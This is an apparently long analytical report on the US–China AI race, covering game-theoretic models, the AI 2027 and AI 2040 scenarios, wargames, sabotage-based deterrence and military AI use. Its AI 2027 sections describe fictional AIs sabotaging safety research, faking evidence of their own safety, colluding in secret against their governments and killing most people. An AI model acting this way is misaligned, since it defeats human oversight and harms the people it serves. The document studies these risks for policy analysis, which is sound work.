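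### Pressure from home

The models treat each country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out the "nested games" inside each country. In the United States, the party in power wants to win the next presidential election, and decisions that help it win may work against the country's long-term interests.

Voters do not necessarily want a race. A poll cited by Roussel and colleagues found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But a president gets little credit for preventing a disaster, and his opponents can easily blame him if China announces a breakthrough. If coming second were worth −5 to him personally, rather than 0, he would have to be about 72% sure of Xi's restraint at q = 0.3 before holding back himself.

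Investment adds to the pressure to speed up. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated-game model, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the immediate profits from accelerating grow. The big American technology companies need customers for the data centres they are building, and a government that slowed them down would hurt investors well before it prevented any catastrophe. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, so Chinese companies and officials also have something to lose from a slowdown.

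Prestige can make a government hurry even when a rival's achievement poses little danger. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until Sputnik embarrassed the country in October 1957. The United States then rushed to launch a satellite, failed publicly in December and succeeded in January. Sputnik carried no weapon, although the rocket that launched it had obvious military uses. A Chinese model that beat every American one on a famous test could have a similar effect in Washington, even if the lead lasted only a few weeks.

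The Communist Party has a political calendar too, even though Xi does not face a contested election. Its next congress is due in 2027, the year of the AI Plus plan's first adoption target. Officials who hope for promotion have good reason to install AI quickly and report success, and less reason to report that a system needs more human checking than they expected. A ministry could therefore hand decisions to AI to please its superiors, without considering the United States at all. An American analyst who saw only the result might still conclude that China was automating its government to gain an advantage.

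## What happens in the published scenarios and exercises?

Scenario writers invent the thefts, meetings and votes through which people might lose control, whereas game-theoretic models reduce each country to one player with a few payoffs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American laboratory, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as their AI systems take over the work of building AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

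Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They first finished an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one that begins from roughly the same point. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the group's median estimates were later, from 2028 to 2035.

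### From the theft to the vote

In the story, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026. By the middle of the year, China's leader fears falling behind. He starts to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent and builds a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese spies expect only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company would notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

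In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model built by the American company OpenBrain. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. The theft gives the Chinese company DeepCent a strong model but no extra chips. By August, DeepCent's AI makes its research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain.

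People at OpenBrain gradually stop being able to follow the work. In April 2027, they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. By June, researchers who suggest an experiment often learn that the AIs tried it three weeks earlier. Agent-4 arrives in September. Its 300,000 copies each think about 50 times as fast as a person, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

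Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The older Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the model had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. When the human researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they write a memo about their concerns. By then Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

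Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to keep using it reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

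### Who decides in the two endings?

If the committee keeps going, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do, so competition within Washington also pushes officials to delegate.

If the committee slows down, researchers cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent starts to catch up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president makes five other American laboratories sell it most of their compute, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's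 compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still draws level by December 2027, but the extra compute slowly puts OpenBrain ahead again.

In both endings, people still hold the offices and sign the orders. The table lists the main points at which they base a decision on something an AI has told them or made for them.

| Ending and date | What leaders decide | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Race, November 2027 | The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Agent-5's evidence that it is safe, including a fake tool for reading its thoughts |
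| Race, 2028 | American commanders take people out of the loop | Agent-5's account of new Chinese weapons |
| Race, 2029 | Both governments replace their AIs with a joint successor | The loyalties of a system that their AIs designed |
| Slowdown, February 2028 | The president decides to overpower China rather than make a deal | Safer-3's analysis of the options |
| Slowdown, April 2028 | OpenBrain lets its AIs design still stronger ones | A safety case written mostly by AIs |
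| Slowdown, June 2028 | China dismisses an American warning that its AI is misaligned | Tests run in data centres whose security that AI may control |
| Slowdown, July 2028 | Both governments approve a peace treaty | What their AIs agreed in private |

The commanders' decision in 2028 is the clearest case of a race to automate decisions. They dislike taking people out of the loop, but they do it because Agent-5 tells them about terrifying Chinese weapons. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States. In several other cases, the rival's progress is mainly a reason not to spend longer checking.

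The slowdown ending turns out well for most people. By April 2028, OpenBrain's researchers can no longer keep up with their AI, Safer-4, so the leaders cannot keep control by having its work checked. If Safer-4 were misaligned, the researchers would not find out until it was too late, but it happens to be aligned. The slowdown helps because it comes early, while people can still read a model's reasoning and learn how to train a better one.

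### What do the two AIs want from each other?

Human diplomacy fails in both endings of "AI 2027". In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is sure that technical checks would catch the other cheating, so they do nothing.

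In the slowdown ending, the AIs then reach the agreement that the diplomats could not. China's DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the American AI, Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because it has more power behind it. DeepCent-2 accepts the rest and agrees to help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of the resources.

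The two AIs do not trust each other either, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce their bargain. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries gradually replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway.

Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy, an attractive peace treaty enforced by the same chips. In 2030, DeepCent-2 sabotages the Chinese government's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls. In the race ending, both AIs are misaligned, so their Consensus-1 serves neither country. It kills almost everyone in 2030.

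This part of the story shows a real weakness in relying on AI negotiators. If two governments cannot verify an agreement themselves and let their AIs design the verification, the AIs also decide what gets enforced. But the plot works only if each AI acts as one coherent negotiator with long-term goals and can trust a successor that its rival helped to design. The story assumes that superintelligence would make both possible.

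### How has the scenario compared with events?

AI 2027's technical forecasts have done better than its main forecast about China. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August grading, put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. The group was pleased with its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", but the group's largest error was to overestimate how prominent AI would become in a survey of public concerns.

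The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has not come true. The authors wrote in August that they would probably have heard if the Party had merged China's AI projects and made compute a top priority. As of December, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are still separate companies. The scenario came closer on the size of the gap, putting DeepCent about six months behind, compared with roughly four months on the index the authors used in August. It also gave China 12% of the world's AI compute, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%.

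The scenario places the theft in February 2027. So far, American agencies have publicly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, but not of stealing weights. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain can protect its weights from criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, which may already be better security than real laboratories have. According to the August grading, it is doubtful that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve the same rating as OpenBrain, partly because neither company is yet secure against its own AI agents.

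Since publication, the forecast dates have moved later and then earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his own median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

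The largest change came in November, after METR estimated how much research at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

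Much therefore depends on METR's estimate for a single company, and that estimate has a wide margin of error. In August, the speed-up of research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people remain sceptical of the new dates, but that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

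The year may matter less than how quickly AI improves once it automates research. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a January 2026 scenario written with help from the AI Futures team, argues that its events could unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035. A later start would give Washington and Beijing more years to prepare, but they might still have only a few months to react once AI began automating research.

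### Should the United States try to win, or make a deal?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for beating China to superintelligence in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI around 2027 and thought the US government would have to take charge through a national project, as it had with the atomic bomb. He argued that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to make superintelligence safe. With that lead, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits if it accepted American rules on the technology.

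*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts. It marks as wrong his prediction that secret American algorithms would create a durable lead, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were three to six months behind at a fraction of the price. It leaves his prediction of a national project open, since the deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed. The mistake about algorithms damages his strategy more than a late project would, because the strategy depends on keeping a lead long enough to use some of it for safety work.

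In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the president follows a plan similar to Aschenbrenner's. He concentrates the country's compute, pulls ahead and gets a deal on American terms. The plan works because Safer-4, the American AI, is aligned and because China's AI betrays China, which a president could hardly count on.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal made much earlier. It presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

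Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed to the new scenario, explains the politics most fully in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The scenario simply assumes that the American government makes good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that helps it. The post argues that China would agree because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

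Under the plan, the two countries keep track of nearly all AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and raise a shared limit on how capable AI may become. In the mid-2030s, they stop at the level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to study how to make stronger ones safe. The plan warns against going too slowly as well as too fast, because arms treaties tend to collapse after a few decades and a small hidden project could eventually catch up.

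*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a safeguard in the plan called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia, so that each country's machines are within easy reach of its rival. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would advance on China's data centres, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them.

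Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead. Under Plan A, Beijing agrees because Chinese companies get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection is strong because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insists on keeping that lead. Plan A avoids the objection by assuming an unusually wise American president.

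Even this cooperative scenario ends with machines making some of the gravest decisions. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, the governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. The American president and China's leader still run daily policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles. Unlike the commanders in AI 2027, the two governments hand over this power together, after years of testing, and not out of fear that the other will be faster.

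Other writers doubt that events will move so fast. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which businesses take years to adopt AI and investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. The loss of investment has not happened, as the big American companies' spending plans show. Slow adoption is still plausible, and it would give both governments more time to choose between racing and a deal.

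### What happens when people play it out?

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game, players represent states, including the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024, facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years reported that AI races destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

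The facilitators also saw how hard it was to align the interests of companies and countries. A government team might want to slow down even though a company team from the same country would lose money if it did. These observations are useful evidence of how agreements can come under strain, but they come from facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, so they cannot show how much a crisis, a persuasive player or a company's incentives contributed to any one decision.

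RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and start in the middle of an emergency. Each scenario combines an acute crisis for the United States with a sign that AI is about to transform the world (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which the players formed a mock Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and had to recommend an American response.

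Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year of the RAND programme, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players each time, including policymakers, researchers and business leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total at hundreds of simulations and presents them as a way to anticipate risks and test strategies. The games suit that purpose, but they are less useful for predicting whether Beijing would cooperate, because players acting as an American committee can only guess how Xi would respond to their recommendation.

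### How much can stories and games prove?

A detailed scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. AI 2027 describes a plausible route by which machines could take control without seizing it, because officials approve every step. It does not show that the route is likely. If a story needs ten events, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

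AI 2027 acknowledges much of this. It calls a lot of its content guesswork, says its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and says the progress from research assistant to superhuman AI could be up to five times faster or slower than it describes. The two 6–4 votes are also invented. The committee has the same evidence in both endings, so the story can't show how a real committee would vote.

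Accurate forecasts of computing power or coding skill are evidence that the authors understand the technology, but not that they can predict what Trump or Xi would do with it. The scenario's clearest political prediction whose date has passed was that China would centralise its AI research by mid-2026, and it was wrong.

Games involve real people, but the players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and they accept rules written by the designers. If those rules make advanced AI dangerous and cooperation effective, players who learn to cooperate have partly just learned how the game works. Running a game another 40 times would show whether groups behave consistently under its rules, but not whether the rules are realistic.

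The scenarios and the wargames are not independent of each other either. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on wargames to write AI 2027, and people who have read it may bring its plot to the next exercise. Designers could test more directly whether fear of a rival's automation drives a race to automate decisions. They could give many groups the same crisis and tell only half of them that the other side had automated its decisions.

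## Would threats of sabotage stop the race or start a war?

In AI 2027, the American president responds to the theft of a model with cyberattacks that do little damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep any country from racing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state completes the attempt.

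### How the threat is meant to work

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. But under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can deter even if the saboteur stays anonymous, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has less reason to start it.

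A government would escalate in steps, first spying on its rival's laboratories, then secretly interfering with the training of a model, then launching open cyberattacks, and then attacking data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave roughly like this anyway. They recommend that governments make the standoff more stable by explaining what would provoke them, building data centres far from cities and not protecting those centres so heavily that a rival panics. *AI 2040* proposes a negotiated version of the same idea, in which each country builds its data centres within its rival's reach.

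The threat can work only if each side can see how far the other has got and both roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. The attack must also do lasting damage, and a government that stops racing must expect to be better off than if it had carried on.

### What can one government see of the other's research?

Large data centres are easy to find, though satellite images gave Cottier and Bye only a rough estimate of the computing power at Horinger. Progress in software is much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms and more efficient training can matter as much as chips. DeepSeek's R1, a publicly released model, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. A model that a laboratory kept for its own research would be easier to miss.

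Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Chinese intelligence has no such authorized access, although Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Spies could probably learn that a laboratory was automating its research, but they would find it much harder to judge how close it was to a decisive advantage, since even the developers have trouble predicting what their next model will do.

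A laboratory that catches a spy cannot easily tell whether he came to measure its progress or to copy its work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage them. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that level of security or justify it to shareholders.

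Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through those inspections.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an "intelligence recursion" as the line, meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists people. That distinction has become harder to apply. A rival watching Anthropic hand more of its engineering to agents would struggle to tell when assistance had become recursion.

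Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. MIRI adds that fully automated research is a very late place to draw the line, because a rival would have little time to respond. It would prefer limits on chip production or the concentration of computing power, which come earlier and are easier to monitor.

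Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and the uncertainty is about how America would respond. A government watching a foreign laboratory, by contrast, may not know whether the event it fears has happened.

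*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, found that no American office was responsible for extending the country's deterrence policies to AI-specific threats. Beijing therefore has little official guidance on how the United States would respond to an attack on an American AI project.

### Would sabotage do lasting damage?

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that the threat was not credible, mainly because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this reason in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

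Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A saboteur could slow a project without hitting every site, and few Chinese sites are as large as Horinger. But Chinese laboratories also rent chips abroad, so an attack on their research might mean attacking a data centre in Malaysia.

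Quieter methods may do less damage, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if somebody corrupts it. Cutting off the electricity may not work quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) studied whether American authorities could shut down a dangerous system on their own soil. It found two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running when their connection to the grid failed.

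The record of sabotage against nuclear programmes is mixed. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium. It never built a bomb, but the programme ended only after the 1991 Gulf War brought in international inspectors. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid made Iraq more determined to build one.

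Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The worm delayed the programme, but Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. The dispute continued, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites.

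A delay could matter more in AI. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind, so sabotage that set American laboratories back six months could put China in front. This makes sabotage more tempting but less useful for enforcing restraint, because Washington could not tell whether Beijing wanted to stop the race or win it. The nuclear cases, such as the attack on Osirak, also involved targets without nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear retaliation.

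Sabotage can also work by creating doubt. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and make the US military afraid to rely on it. Such a claim would require almost no resources, though Washington might dismiss it as a bluff.

If laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, saboteurs would lose their mildest forms of attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

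### Would a country gain anything by stopping?

Rehman and colleagues objected that a government that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope the attack fails. If it reached superintelligence first, it could perhaps prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The threat would force that state to spend money on defences, encourage it to avoid the riskiest methods, and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage would make superintelligence slower and more expensive to build, but not that it would prevent everyone from completing it.

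MIRI's account of tabletop exercises suggests that sabotage would slow the race but not stop it. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. The account mentions no game in which sabotage, or even military strikes, halted development. The sample is small, and the players were guessing how well their attacks would work.

Stopping becomes more attractive if the rival stops too. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to attack American AI projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects. But under current policy Washington is determined to keep its lead, so Beijing has little reason to expect an even bargain. A Chinese leader who halted a project under threat might therefore expect Washington to use the time to get further ahead.

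### Why might a state strike early?

Wars are destructive, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained that they may still fail if one state is about to become much stronger, because it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength later. This commitment problem is more specific than the security dilemma, because it can cause a war even if both sides know each other's capabilities.

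Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 100. In a war, each would have an even chance of taking everything but would lose 10 from the fighting, so each expects 40 from war and prefers an even split of 50. One state will soon have superintelligence and could then leave the other with 5, but it promises to keep the even split. The other state does better by waiting than by going to war now only if it is at least 78% sure its rival will keep that promise. If each side would lose 30 in a war because both have nuclear weapons, the threshold falls to 33%.

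*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise would be hard to believe. Breaking it might hurt a president's reputation, but lasting dominance would far outweigh that harm, and American voters might not punish him for breaking his word to Beijing. He might also change his mind once he had the power, or his successor might never have agreed with him. China could be alarmed even if the White House had no plan for dominance. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

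Patell and Guest are more hopeful when Beijing is uncertain. China might doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If Beijing gave each of these claims an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. In the example, waiting would then be the better choice even if the harm from war were only 10. The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing its AI's behavior, though Beijing would need a way to check that the Pentagon's models had the same rules.

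Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because countermeasures could defeat attempts to find every submarine and mobile launcher or to build a perfect missile shield. They reply that a mistaken fear of such an attack could still make leaders quick to strike. Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, and that Chinese experts, according to most reports, see no moment of strategic defeat approaching. He wants the two governments to become more resilient and to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. METR's estimate, published months later, weakens his case that laboratory progress will be gradual, but offers little evidence about how quickly armies could use the results.

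Assuming that the United States is ahead, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a brake, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to become a war. These are one analyst's judgements, but a policy with those odds would be a very dangerous way to slow AI.

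### Who would have time to decide?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI thinks the process could plausibly move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. With six months' warning, a president could ask for better intelligence and call Xi. If he expected only days, his staff would have to prepare the attack in advance and agree on what should trigger it. They might then let software both watch for the trigger and launch the attack. The essay in AI Frontiers briefly raises the possibility that officials' sabotage plans already activate automatically.

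Cyberattacks would be the easiest response to automate because they are already software. A leader may also find it easier to pre-approve an attack on a training run than one that would kill people, and he could tell himself that the damage was reversible.

False alarms would make threats of sabotage dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and a warning system detects 90% of real cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real, and in a year without any breakthrough there would still be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Officials could look for a second source before acting, but a system built to respond at once would attack. People also make mistakes under time pressure. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report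 that in spring 2026 American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of false intelligence that an analyst had generated with a language model.

If Beijing suspected that Washington had automated its response, it would have a reason to automate its own, or to attack the American system first. Gradual escalation would also lose much of its purpose, because a government that has suffered a small act of sabotage needs time to find out what happened, decide whether to stop, and tell its rival. Two automated systems could go from sabotaging a training run to attacking each other's power grids before either leader learned of the first attack.

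## Could the speed of war push leaders into letting machines decide?

Automated sabotage is still hypothetical, but armed forces have used weapons that fire without a person's approval for well over a century. Nineteenth-century naval mines exploded on contact, and air defence systems such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome have long had fully automatic modes. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, gives these examples in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). In each case, people decide in advance where the weapon may fire and at what. AI could put similar time pressure on choices that people have usually made one at a time, such as which building to bomb or how to answer an attack.

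### How a commander runs out of time

Suppose a fleet has 12 minutes between the first sign of a missile attack and the impact. Its staff need four minutes to interpret the sensor data and two to fire, so the commander has six minutes to think. The enemy then buys faster missiles, and the 12 minutes shrink to six. The fleet buys software that cuts the interpretation to one minute, but the commander still has only three. If even faster missiles cut the total to four minutes, he has one. Machines can speed up every step except his thinking, so he either approves a response in advance or accepts the software's first recommendation.

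The enemy's commanders now face a fleet that responds in a third of the time, which gives them reason to cut human checks too. They cannot tell whether the fleet is faster because it has better software or because it has dropped a check, just as a laboratory cannot tell why its rival is faster.

Volume can have the same effect as speed. Lindsay points out that an army that sees farther and hits faster has far more information to process. In February 2026 American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If an officer took half an hour to review each target, the reviews would take 500 hours, so 21 officers would have to work the full 24 hours to finish them. A commander without that many reviewers has to strike fewer targets or review them less carefully.

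People can give up a decision to a machine in two ways. The first is formal delegation, in which a rule or an order lets the machine act without a person's approval, as when a Patriot crew switches to automatic mode. The second is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. An officer with this bias keeps the authority to refuse but approves whatever the software proposes.

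In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile, and its operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted that classification. In 2024 Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that early in the Gaza war they had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. Lindsay classes Lavender as decision support because people formally make the decisions, but 20 seconds is too short to examine the evidence.

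Training may help people avoid trusting AI too much. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, while those who knew nothing were slightly wary and those who knew a lot were better at judging when to trust it. The participants were civilians under no threat, so soldiers may behave differently. Still, an army that gives AI to everyone at once will have many users who know only a little about it.

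### What has the Pentagon ordered?

In a January memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No other public American document comes as close to stating the reasoning behind a race to automate decisions.

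Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn where a new model fails. He counts testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers", and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials are to measure how fast each leading project deploys AI. One of these projects will give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. Another, Agent Network, will develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

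Most of this concerns how quickly the department installs software, rather than who approves an attack. Several projects deal with simulation, intelligence or office work. But the public text contains no rule on human control of weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it didn't define "appropriate". *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, describes the push as more than an efficiency drive, because it changes who holds decision-making authority.

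### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. The system used Anthropic's model Claude to summarise documents and help planners set priorities. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that the US campaign in Iran hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI.

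Some of that speed protected people. Brennan cites an Air Force general who credits AI with getting warnings of Iranian threats to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Faster warnings give pilots more time to decide.

The United States appears to have used much of the time saved in targeting to carry out more strikes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told Newsweek that operators had very little time to check whether targets were legitimate. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that he had nearly run out of targets on his list, but the war was still going on in November.

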